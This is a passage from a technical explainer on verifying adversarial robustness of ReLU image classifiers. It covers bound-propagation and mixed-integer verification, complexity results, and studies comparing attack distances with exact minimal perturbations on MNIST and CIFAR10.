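which is the true class's logit minus the logit of class $j$. If the smallest margin over the region is positive for all nine wrong classes, the image has no adversarial example within the radius. The verifier doesn't need the exact minimum for this. Any number that provably lies below the minimum will do, as long as it is positive.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the main methods:

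$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad y=0.5+h_1-h_2,\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

Here $x$ represents the only pixel and $y$ the margin. The two neurons always cancel, so $y$ is 0.5 for every $x$ and there is no adversarial example. A verifier has difficulty bounding the two neurons while keeping track of how their values change together.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method gives every neuron a lowest and a highest possible value and works through the network layer by layer. If the outputs of one layer lie between $\underline h$ and $\overline h$, the weighted sums in the next layer lie between

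$$\underline s=W^+\underline h+W^-\overline h+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline s=W^+\overline h+W^-\underline h+b,$$

where $W^+$ contains only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. The ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

In the example, each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so $y\ge 0.5+0-1=-0.5$. The value $-0.5$ would need $h_1=0$ and $h_2=1$ at the same time, which no $x$ can produce. Interval bounds allow it because they store only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, not how the neurons depend on each other. As a result, they can't certify this network.

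Interval bounds are exact for the weighted sums in the first layer, because pixels vary independently under L∞, but errors build up in later layers. Some training methods adapt the network so that these bounds are tight enough to be useful.

The intervals also show which neurons make the problem hard. If a neuron's input is never negative within the region, its ReLU changes nothing, and if the input is never positive, the output is always zero. Both kinds are called stable, and an exact method can treat them as linear. Only unstable neurons, whose input can have either sign, need further work.

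### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. For an unstable neuron with input $s$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$,

$$\alpha s\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(s)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}(s-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the verifier is free to choose the lower slope $\alpha$. In the example, $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so the upper line is $(x+1)/2$. With a lower slope of 1/2,

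$$y\;\ge\;0.5+\frac{x}{2}-\frac{x+1}{2}=0.$$

The bound has risen from $-0.5$ to 0 because both lines are still functions of $x$ and their slopes cancel. This is not yet a proof, because a certificate requires a positive margin. The choice of slope matters because the bound for a general $\alpha$ is $(\alpha-\frac12)x$, and at $\alpha=0$ or $\alpha=1$ its minimum is $-0.5$, no better than the intervals.

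In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the margin and works backwards. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with its lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until only pixels remain, in an expression $c\cdot x'+d$. The minimum of that expression over an L∞ radius is at least

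$$c\cdot x+d-\varepsilon\sum_i|c_i|.$$

No choice of slope gives a bound above 0 in the example. The tightest convex region around one neuron's graph is a triangle, and at $x=0$ that triangle contains the outputs 0 and 1/2. A method that relaxes each neuron separately must therefore allow $h_1=0$ and $h_2=1/2$, which gives $y=0$.

The same limit affects real networks. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds this kind of relaxation allows. One of their adversarially trained MNIST networks had 84.14% accuracy under PGD at radius 0.1. A fast version of the linear bounds certified 28.66% of test images and the best possible version certified 38.41%, while a mixed-integer solver proved at least 65.63% robust. For networks without certified training, the smallest adversarial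 perturbations PGD found on ten MNIST images were 1.5 to 5 times as large as the distances certified by linear bounds.

Tighter bounds must relate neurons to one another, which takes more computation. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* compares three kinds of bound on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at radius 0.1. Linear bounds certified 12.31% of the tested images. Adding constraints on selected products of two values raised this to 52.31%, at about 19 seconds per image. A semidefinite relaxation, which constrains all such products together, certified 86.15% but took almost five and a half hours per image. Accuracy under the PGD attack was 90.00%, so at most 3.85% of the images were robust but not certified by the semidefinite relaxation.

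### The mixed-integer encoding

An exact method has to describe the ReLU itself. Tjeng and colleagues do this by giving each unstable neuron a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1. With input $s$ between $l$ and $u$, the output $h$ satisfies

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge s,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le s-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $a=0$, the third constraint gives $h\le 0$, so $h=0$, and the second then requires $s\le 0$. If $a=1$, the fourth constraint gives $h\le s$, so $h=s$, and the first then requires $s\ge 0$. These are the two cases of a ReLU. The rest of the network is linear, so minimising the margin becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which commercial solvers exist.

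The example has two switches and therefore four cases:

| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Possible $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $-1$ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | $x$ | $x$ | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The minimum is 0.5, the true value.

Any valid limits $l$ and $u$ give the same answer, but their width greatly affects the running time. If the solver lets $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities describe the same triangle as the linear bounds. Wider limits make that triangle larger and the solver's first estimates worse. Tjeng and colleagues therefore compute interval bounds first and solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined.

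They measured the effect of such choices on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. Their full method took 3.52 seconds per image on average. Computing the limits over all valid images, rather than only those within the radius, raised the average to 57.96 seconds. Replacing $l$ and $u$ with a symmetric pair $-M$ and $M$, as several earlier encodings did, raised it to 4,598 seconds.

### Branch and bound

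Trying every combination of switches is hopeless for a real network, since $n$ unstable neurons have $2^n$ combinations. Branch and bound avoids most of them by combining case splits with the cheap bounds above:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for the whole region. If it is positive, stop: the margin is proved positive.
2. Otherwise, check whether the search has found a real image with a margin of zero or less. If so, stop: the certificate fails, and a negative margin gives an adversarial example.
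3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into two branches, one where its input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero.
4. Bound each branch separately, discard those with a positive bound, and keep splitting the rest.

In the example, the linear bound for the whole region is 0, so the verifier splits on the sign of $x$. For $x\le 0$ both neurons output 0, and for $x\ge 0$ both output $x$. The margin is exactly 0.5 in each branch, so the search ends after one split.

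A split helps only if it tightens the bounds. On the branch $x\ge 0$, interval bounds still place both neurons between 0 and 1 and still give $-0.5$. They would need pieces narrower than 0.5, so at least three on that branch. That is manageable with one pixel, but cutting the range of each of 784 pixels into three would produce $3^{784}$ pieces.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a solver that postpones splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. When checking whether $y\le 0$ is possible in the example, it might first reach $x=0$, $h_1=0$ and $h_2=0.5$. These values satisfy every linear constraint but violate $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Setting $h_2$ to 0 fixes this but raises $y$ to 0.5, which violates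 $y\le 0$. When such repairs don't produce an answer, Reluplex splits the neuron into its two cases.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Many of the ReLUs never needed a split, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more.

More recent verifiers replace the linear program in each branch with linear bounds with optimised slopes. The best known, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors, and its memory use grows with the number of open branches. In tests reported in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, it ran out of memory on two MNIST networks when the verification radius rose from 0.1, the radius used in training, to 0.15.

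### From a yes-or-no answer to a distance

Binary search over the radius can find the distance to the decision boundary using a yes-or-no verifier. The search keeps a lower limit, within which the verifier has proved there is no adversarial example, and an upper limit, at which one is known. Each step runs the verifier at the radius halfway between the two. If the verifier proves there is no adversarial example within that radius, the radius becomes the new lower limit; if it finds one, the distance to that example becomes the new upper limit.

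The lower limit starts at zero, and an attack supplies the first upper limit. Suppose the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.040. The verifier then tests 0.020 and proves that no adversarial example exists within that distance, so the smallest distance lies between 0.020 and 0.040. It next tests 0.030 and finds an example at distance 0.029, which narrows the interval to between 0.020 and 0.029. Six calls are enough to narrow the original interval to less than 0.001. Starting from an upper limit of 1, the largest possible L∞ distance, would take ten calls, and the extra ones would be at large radii, where more neurons are unstable.

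If a call runs out of time, both limits remain valid, but the search may not narrow them further. The result is then a range instead of a single distance, and its upper end may be no smaller than the distance the attack found.

With the mixed-integer encoding, a solver can also minimise the distance directly. For L∞, it minimises a variable $\varepsilon$ subject to $-\varepsilon\le x'_i-x_i\le\varepsilon$ for every pixel and to the network misclassifying $x'$. For L2, the objective is quadratic, which requires a different type of solver.

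### Exact distances for ten MNIST digits

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used binary search with Reluplex to measure how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbation and to test whether adversarial training moves the decision boundary. They chose ten MNIST test images arbitrarily and paired each with its nine wrong labels, which gave 90 cases. The Carlini-Wagner attack supplied a starting point for each case, and the search continued until the interval was narrower than 0.001.

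The network had to be tiny, so Carlini and colleagues used a fully connected one with about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons, which classified 97% of digits correctly. They trained one version normally and another with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and measured distance under L∞ and L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Reluplex can handle L1 because $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)-x$, but this encoding adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

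| Network | Norm | Completed runs | Mean attack distance, completed | Mean minimum, completed | Mean attack distance, all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.063 |
| Normal training | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 7.551 |
| Adversarial training | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 0.219 |
| Adversarial training | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 8.187 |

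Under L∞, the exact minimum distance was on average about 12% below the attack's for both networks. In many individual cases, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues traced these failures to gradient descent settling in a local minimum. The attack could find the true nearest example after a small step towards it from the original image, but random steps did not help much. When the attack did badly for one wrong label, it often did badly for the others on the same image. On the adversarially trained network, the exact distances for the digit 9 were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's.

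Reluplex solved 35 cases under L∞ for both the normally trained and the adversarially trained network. Across these cases, adversarial training raised the mean smallest perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The paper calls this an improvement of 423%, but that is the ratio of the two means; the increase is about 323%. In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average.

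These distances are exact to within the search tolerance of 0.001, so no future attack can improve on them by more than that in those 35 cases. This is strong evidence that adversarial training moved the boundary for this network and these images, and did more than defeat the attacks of the time, but it is weak evidence about how much adversarial training helps in general. The cases come from at most ten images, and results for different labels of the same image are related, so they amount to far fewer than 35 independent observations. There was also only one network of each kind.

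Reluplex finished mostly on cases where the adversarial example was close. For the normally trained network, the attack distance averaged 0.042 over the completed runs but about 0.078 over the rest. This selection probably inflates the factor of 4.2. The attack distances rose from 0.042 to 0.18 on the 35 shared cases, a factor of 4.3, but from 0.063 to 0.219 over all 90 cases, a factor of 3.5. The attack distances are only upper limits on the smallest perturbation, so 3.5 isn't an exact correction, but it suggests that the solved cases were unusually favourable to the defence.

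Each case measures the distance to one particular wrong label, but an image's decision boundary distance is the smallest over all nine wrong labels, so these means are also not average decision boundary distances. Finding an image's decision boundary distance exactly requires either all nine minima or proofs that the unsolved labels lie further away than the smallest minimum found.

The adversarially trained network was much easier to solve, with 81 completed runs under L∞ compared with 38 for the normally trained network. Carlini and colleagues could not explain this. They found no significant difference in how often the two networks' ReLUs switched between the original image and the adversarial example. The pattern reappeared when Salman and colleagues ran a different solver, the mixed-integer verifier, on two MNIST networks of the same size at radius 0.05, with an hour per case. It left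 40.67% of test images undecided for the normally trained network and 5.27% for the adversarially trained one.

### Mixed-integer results on MNIST and CIFAR10

MIPVerify, the solver by Tjeng and colleagues, found minimum distances on small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. This made it possible to evaluate whole test sets and larger networks. The table gives the results as accuracies. Robust accuracy is a range where the solver ran out of time on some images.

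| Dataset | Training and network | L∞ radius | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Missed by PGD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial, fully connected | 0.1 | 90.97 | 90.26 | 0.71 |
| MNIST | Adversarial, convolutional | 0.1 | 95.90 | 92.79–95.79 | at least 0.11 |
| MNIST | Certified, small convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 1.14 |
| MNIST | Certified, small convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 3.09 |
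| MNIST | Certified, small convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 9.76 |
| MNIST | Certified, large convolutional | 0.3 | 80.30 | 75.81–75.88 | at least 4.42 |
| CIFAR10 | Certified, small convolutional | 2/255 | 51.77 | 49.80–50.16 | at least 1.61 |
| CIFAR10 | Certified, residual | 8/255 | 23.48 | 22.40–22.71 | at least 0.77 |

The solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded, and for some on which it had failed. The number of these failures grew with the radius. At radius 0.4 on MNIST, PGD overstated robust accuracy by almost ten points.

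The gaps look larger when measured only on images that the network classifies correctly but that have an adversarial example within the radius, since PGD can miss only these. For the small convolutional networks with certified training, PGD missed 11% of these images at radius 0.1, 18% at 0.2, 21% at 0.3 and 43% at 0.4.

Tjeng and colleagues then grouped MNIST images by their exact minimum distance and ran PGD from one random starting point per image. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but much less often when it lay just inside the radius. They suggest that in the second case adversarial examples occupy only a small part of the region, so fewer starting points lead to one. Restarts should therefore recover some of the missed examples, and the 43% is a failure rate for a fairly weak attack. They also point out that somebody could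 exploit this weakness by training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the radius and it looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

The CIFAR10 results are nearly exact, but the networks are too inaccurate for most uses. The residual network has 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver reached its time limit on only 0.31% of images, but the network classifies only 27.07% of unperturbed images correctly. Its certified training made it easy to verify but greatly reduced its accuracy.

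The same encoding also gives different results with different solvers. For the small MNIST network at radius 0.1, the commercial solver Gurobi gave the exact figure of 95.62%. Two free solvers, Cbc and GLPK, only bounded it, Cbc between 95.18% and 95.70% and GLPK between 92.70% and 96.50%. GLPK also found fewer adversarial examples than PGD.

Small changes to a network can also make it easier to verify. For one MNIST network, the solver left 16.45% of images undecided. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero and rescaled the rest. Clean accuracy fell by 0.04 points, and the undecided share fell to 3.23%. Certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%, although the solver found slightly more adversarial examples. Most of the gain therefore came from easier proofs rather than greater robustness.

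### Why the problem is hard, and how hard

Deciding whether an adversarial example exists for a ReLU network is NP-complete. If one exists, there is short evidence for it that a program can check quickly. A fast method for deciding whether one exists would also give a fast method for every other problem whose "yes" answers have such evidence.

Katz and colleagues published a proof that a more general problem is NP-complete, namely deciding whether some input in a given set can produce an output in another set. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The original proof used the input itself as evidence that such an input exists, but a list of real numbers may have no short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-or-off state of each ReLU. Once these states are known, the network is linear,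 and a linear program finds a suitable input in polynomial time.

For the other half of the proof, they turn the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not A" becomes $1-A$, and a clause $A\lor B\lor C$ becomes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-A-B-C)$, which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The clause outputs add up to the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfied.

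The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, and the original proof failed to exclude these. The repaired version adds

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12$$

for each input and requires $z=0$, which holds only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer.

Marro and Lombardi proved the result for adversarial examples specifically, where the input must lie within a given radius of an image and change the network's answer. Their proof assumes that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as image files do. The opposite task, proving that no adversarial example exists, is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is short evidence that an image is not robust, but in general nobody knows of equally short evidence of robustness.

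NP-completeness alone does not prove that the running time must be exponential. It rules out polynomial time only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Even then, the running time could grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential, as $2^{\sqrt n}$ does.

Researchers used to close this gap with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs exponential time in $n$. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it by solving 3-SAT in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, slightly less than exponential. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older assumption that remains open. This hypothesis states that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\delta}}$,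 for any fixed $\delta>0$.

Their argument applies to networks too, because the construction above uses a fixed number of ReLUs per variable and clause. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis holds, the worst-case time for deciding what a network with $k$ ReLUs can output grows almost exponentially in $k$.

The new algorithms do not help verifiers in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved one of them and calculated how large a formula must be for it to overtake the best earlier methods. Even with only one clause per variable, the formula would need about $2^{420}$ clauses, far more than any computer could store.

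Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how hard a particular trained network is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same layers and 4,804 ReLUs each. Verification took 3.52 seconds per image for the network with certified training, which had 121 unstable ReLUs on average, and 135.74 seconds for the one with adversarial training, which had 546. Even 121 unstable ReLUs allow about $10^{36}$ combinations of states, but the solver's bounds on the first network were tight enough that more than 95% of images needed no branching.

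## How close attacks come to the smallest perturbation

Carlini and colleagues tested ten MNIST digits on two networks and found that the nearest adversarial example was about 12% closer than the one a strong attack had found. That sample is too small to tell whether the gap is typical. Marro and Lombardi made the same kind of comparison on a much larger scale when they built UG100, running seven attacks and an exact solver on 18 small networks with more than 2,200 test images per network. They obtained about 35,000 exact decision boundary distances under the L∞ norm.

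### The design of UG100

Each dataset has three architectures, labelled A, B and C. On MNIST, A is fully connected with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, while B and C each have one convolutional layer, with 256 and 288 neurons respectively. On CIFAR10, A and B each have one convolutional layer, with 1,800 and 980 neurons, and C has two, with 464 neurons in total. MNIST A has the most parameters (79,510) and CIFAR10 C the fewest (1,922).

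Marro and Lombardi trained each architecture in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and ReLU training. The PGD radius was 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR10. ReLU training adds a penalty on unstable ReLUs to adversarial training and removes very small weights, which makes the network easier for a solver to analyze.

The seven attacks are the fast gradient method, PGD, the basic iterative method (PGD without a random start), DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, Brendel-Bethge and uniform noise. Four of these need a radius, so Marro and Lombardi shrank it step by step and then used binary search to find the smallest radius at which the attack still worked. For each image, they kept the shortest distance that any of the seven attacks reached. They did this for two pools of attacks with different settings. They tuned the "strong" pool by hand for about three months, and most of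 its iterative attacks take thousands of steps. Most iterative attacks in the "balanced" pool take 200 or fewer.

The mixed-integer solver MIPVerify computed the exact distances. It first searched only up to 1.05 times the shortest attack distance, and searched up to twice that distance if numerical errors left it without a solution. It could then run for up to two hours to prove that its answer was the smallest possible. The whole process, including the strong attacks and test runs, took about 45,000 core-hours. The balanced pool took about eight hours on a single desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

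### How far off the attacks were

The strong pool's mean distance was 4.09% above the exact mean on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR10, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset. The balanced pool's figures were similar, at 4.65% and 2.04%. The table gives the strong pool's results for each network. "Solved" is the share of images for which the solver proved its distance optimal, and the last two columns cover only those images.

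| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Solved (%) | Overestimate (%) | Within 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | Ordinary | 95.87 | 95.40 | 1.51 | 98.16 |
| MNIST A | Adversarial | 94.24 | 99.60 | 2.48 | 81.43 |
| MNIST A | ReLU | 93.57 | 82.46 | 2.14 | 84.33 |
| MNIST B | Ordinary | 89.63 | 74.61 | 3.38 | 97.36 |
| MNIST B | Adversarial | 84.54 | 85.68 | 4.34 | 75.09 |
| MNIST B | ReLU | 83.69 | 75.55 | 4.80 | 68.02 |
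| MNIST C | Ordinary | 90.71 | 86.21 | 4.52 | 96.92 |
| MNIST C | Adversarial | 87.35 | 97.28 | 8.76 | 48.78 |
| MNIST C | ReLU | 85.67 | 95.63 | 4.84 | 68.24 |
| CIFAR10 A | Ordinary | 53.98 | 81.18 | 1.62 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR10 A | Adversarial | 50.77 | 82.50 | 4.42 | 95.88 |
| CIFAR10 A | ReLU | 32.85 | 92.73 | 0.26 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR10 B | Ordinary | 55.81 | 56.32 | 1.44 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR10 B | Adversarial | 51.35 | 58.88 | 3.17 | 97.69 |
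| CIFAR10 B | ReLU | 37.33 | 81.67 | 1.38 | 98.81 |
| CIFAR10 C | Ordinary | 47.85 | 100.00 | 2.11 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR10 C | Adversarial | 45.19 | 100.00 | 3.10 | 97.14 |
| CIFAR10 C | ReLU | 32.27 | 100.00 | 2.35 | 96.12 |

The overestimate varied widely between networks. On MNIST C with adversarial training, the pool overestimated by 8.76%, and fewer than half of its distances were within 1/255 of the exact value. For all six architectures, the overestimate was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, so the attacks were less accurate on adversarially trained networks, whose robustness people usually want to measure. Attacks would therefore exaggerate how much adversarial training helps. For MNIST C, the overestimate rises from 4.52% with ordinary training to 8.76% with adversarial training, so the ratio of the adversarially trained network's mean distance to the ordinary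 network's would be about 4% too high.

The natural tolerance of 1/255, one step in pixel value in an image file, is looser on CIFAR10, where it is half the radius used in adversarial training, than on MNIST, where it is about 8% of that radius. A CIFAR10 image with an exact distance of 1.6/255 and an attack distance of 2.4/255 would count as a close match, although anyone relying on the attack would wrongly conclude that the image is robust at 2/255. Even the fast gradient method, which overestimated CIFAR10 distances by 31.80%, came within 1/255 on 69.20% of images. The strong pool's average of 98.40% within 1/255 on CIFAR10 is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, and it does not show that the attacks did better there than on MNIST, where the average was 79.81%.

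### Which attacks mattered

Marro and Lombardi also measured each attack alone and the pool with one attack left out at a time. The figures below are average percentage overestimates with the strong settings. For comparison, the full pool's figures are 4.09% and 2.21%.

| Attack | MNIST, alone | MNIST, pool without it | CIFAR10, alone | CIFAR10, pool without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 10.90 | 4.35 | 19.97 | 2.21 |
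| PGD | 10.98 | 4.26 | 19.36 | 2.50 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.52 | 4.65 | 10.67 | 3.83 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 18.50 | 6.76 | 508.66 | 2.54 |
| DeepFool | 21.59 | 4.33 | 6.11 | 4.02 |
| Fast gradient | 44.43 | 4.09 | 31.80 | 2.21 |
| Uniform noise | 414.47 | 4.09 | 1206.79 | 2.21 |

An attack's average error alone doesn't show how much it contributes to a pool of attacks. On MNIST, Brendel-Bethge had a larger average error than PGD, but removing it from the pool worsened the results far more than removing any other attack. It came within 1/255 of the exact distance on 58.78% of images, more than any other single attack, but sometimes had large errors that raised its average. In a pool, another attack usually makes up for those errors by finding a better distance for the same image.

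More computation did not always help. On CIFAR10, the Brendel-Bethge attack overestimated the smallest perturbation by 508.66% with the strong settings and by 50.64% with the balanced ones. The strong settings used a step size a hundred times smaller, probably too small to bring the search back from its noisy starting image. This helps explain why the balanced pool slightly beat the strong one on CIFAR10. Measuring the size of this error requires exact distances, which attacks alone do not provide.

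A few well-chosen attacks give most of the benefit of using them all. On MNIST, Brendel-Bethge, Carlini-Wagner and PGD together overestimated the smallest perturbation by 4.71%. On CIFAR10, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD together overestimated it by 2.54%. Leaving out both uniform noise and the fast gradient method made no visible difference.

### What the correlation does and doesn't mean

Marro and Lombardi care more about whether attack distances are predictable than whether they are exact, because a constant error is easy to correct. They therefore fitted a straight line between the attack distances and the exact ones for each network, and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in one quantity that the line accounts for. R² averaged 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR10 for the strong pool, and 0.990 and 0.998 for the balanced pool. The lowest value for the strong pool was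 0.981, again on MNIST C with adversarial training. A later section covers how they use such a fit to correct attack distances.

These are strong correlations, but R² doesn't change when every distance is multiplied by the same constant. Uniform noise on CIFAR10 produced distances about 13 times too long and still had an R² of 0.910. R² also measures errors relative to the spread of distances across images, which can be wide. At an R² of 0.99, the typical error around the line is a tenth of that spread, since $\sqrt{1-0.99}=0.1$. If the distances had a standard deviation of 0.03, the errors would have a standard deviation of about 0.003, or three-quarters of 1/255. An error of that size can change whether an image close to the chosen radius counts as robust, though it hardly matters for images far from the radius.

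### The missing cases and the choice of networks

The comparison leaves out every image for which the solver could not prove that the distance it found was optimal. Averaged over networks, this excluded 11.95% of images on MNIST and 16.30% on CIFAR10, but the figure was almost 44% for CIFAR10 B with ordinary training.

The missing images are probably not a random sample. The solver's search region depends on the attack distance, so a poor attack result makes the region larger. If the attack overshoots by 50%, the solver starts with a region about 1.6 times as wide as the true distance, in which more ReLUs are unstable. The solver is therefore more likely to run out of time on images where the attacks did badly, and those images drop out of the comparison. For CIFAR10 B with ordinary training, the attacks overestimated the distance by 1.44% on solved images. If they had overestimated by 10%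 on the unsolved images, and those had similar distances, the overestimate across all images would be about 5%.

This worry is smaller for the networks with few or no missing cases. The solver finished every image on all three versions of CIFAR10 C, where the pool overestimated by between 2.11% and 3.10%, so the small errors there reflect the architecture and not missing images. The solver also finished 97.28% of images on the network with the worst attack error, so a large error doesn't always stop it from finishing. It is unknown how much the exclusions make the attacks look more accurate on the other networks, especially CIFAR10 B.

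Marro and Lombardi also selected the networks, spending about four months looking by hand for architectures and training settings that gave reasonable accuracy and still let the solver finish. A network with few unstable ReLUs is nearly linear around an image, which makes it easy for both a solver and a gradient attack. UG100 has some evidence of this connection. ReLU training, which aims to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, gave a smaller attack error than plain adversarial training for five of the six architectures. On CIFAR10 A, the error fell from 4.42% to 0.26%.

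These percentages may not apply to the networks in RobustBench. No CIFAR10 network in UG100 classifies more than 55.81% of clean images correctly, and the best one with ReLU training reaches 37.33%. Deeper networks have many more places where a gradient search can get stuck, so a small attack error on UG100 is best read as a result about small, shallow networks and carefully tuned attacks. Marro and Lombardi warn that the results may not hold for other defended models.

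### From a distance error to an accuracy error

As the first section showed, the effect of a distance error on robust accuracy depends on how many images lie close to the radius. If an attack overestimates every distance by a fraction $\delta$, it wrongly counts as robust, at radius $\varepsilon$, the correctly classified images with

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\delta}<d^*(x)\le\varepsilon.$$

With an overestimate of 4.09% and a radius of 0.1, these are the images whose exact distance is between 0.0961 and 0.1. If distances were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, about 2% of images would be in that band, and attacked accuracy would be about two points too high. If a third of the images were in the band, attacked accuracy would be 33 points too high. Tjeng and colleagues warned that distances could bunch like this if somebody trained a network to place its adversarial examples just inside the test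 radius.

Measuring the size of this effect requires the distribution of exact distances. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured that distribution for 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. For each network, they used the images it classified correctly among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. They searched for each image's critical radius, the largest radius at which a verifier proves the network robust. The search covered 200 radii between 0.001 and 0.399, with two verification runs at a time and a limit of one hour per run. Time-outs and other failures loosened the result in only 61 of 2,301 cases.

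Which of two of the networks looks more robust depends on the radius chosen for the evaluation. At radius 0.012, net was robust on 100% of the training images and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At radius 0.04, net was robust on 49% and relu_4_1024 on 66%.

An attack that overestimates distances by the same percentage on two networks can still favour one of them, because more of that network's images have a critical radius near the radius being tested. In the same figures, 51% of net's images have a critical radius between 0.012 and 0.04, or about 1.8% of images per 0.001 of radius. An attack that overestimated every distance by 4.09%, UG100's average for MNIST, would overstate net's accuracy at radius 0.03 by about two percentage points. At 8.76%, the worst case in UG100, it would overstate the accuracy by more than four points. The error would be about half as large for relu_4_1024, which has 27% of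 its images in the same interval.

Bosman and colleagues found that the critical radii of 11 of the 12 networks were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. Most radii in such a distribution are fairly small, and a few are much larger. If the pattern held generally, a modest sample of images would be enough to estimate a network's whole curve. The evidence is limited, though, because with about 100 images per network, a statistical test can easily miss a moderate departure from the log-normal shape. The test images also come from the neater first half of the MNIST test file, so their radii may be larger than usual.

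The pattern also did not hold for most of the adversarially trained networks that Bosman and colleagues tried. They found that complete verification on CIFAR10 took too much computation to give dependable distributions. Nobody can yet say how many images have a smallest adversarial perturbation close to 8/255 for the networks that people most often compare by accuracy under attack.

An image's critical radius on one network is a weak predictor of its critical radius on another. The rank correlation between two networks' critical radii, where 1 means the same ordering of images, averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, and was only 0.13 for one pair of networks. An image's critical radius can be close to the perturbation limit on one network and well above or below it on another, so attacks will also misjudge different images on different networks.

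### AttackBench and local optimality

Averaged over all radii instead of measured at one, the accuracy error has a simple relation to the distances. Write $A(\varepsilon)$ for attacked accuracy and $R(\varepsilon)$ for robust accuracy. Each correctly classified image adds $1/N$ to the difference between them at every radius from $d^*(x)$ up to $a(x)$, so

$$\int_0^\infty \big(A(\varepsilon)-R(\varepsilon)\big)\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,f(x_i)=y_i}\big(a(x_i)-d^*(x_i)\big).$$

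The area between the two curves is the average distance error per image. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, scores attacks by such areas. The networks it tests are far too large for an exact solver, so it replaces the exact distance with the shortest distance any of its attacks found for the image.

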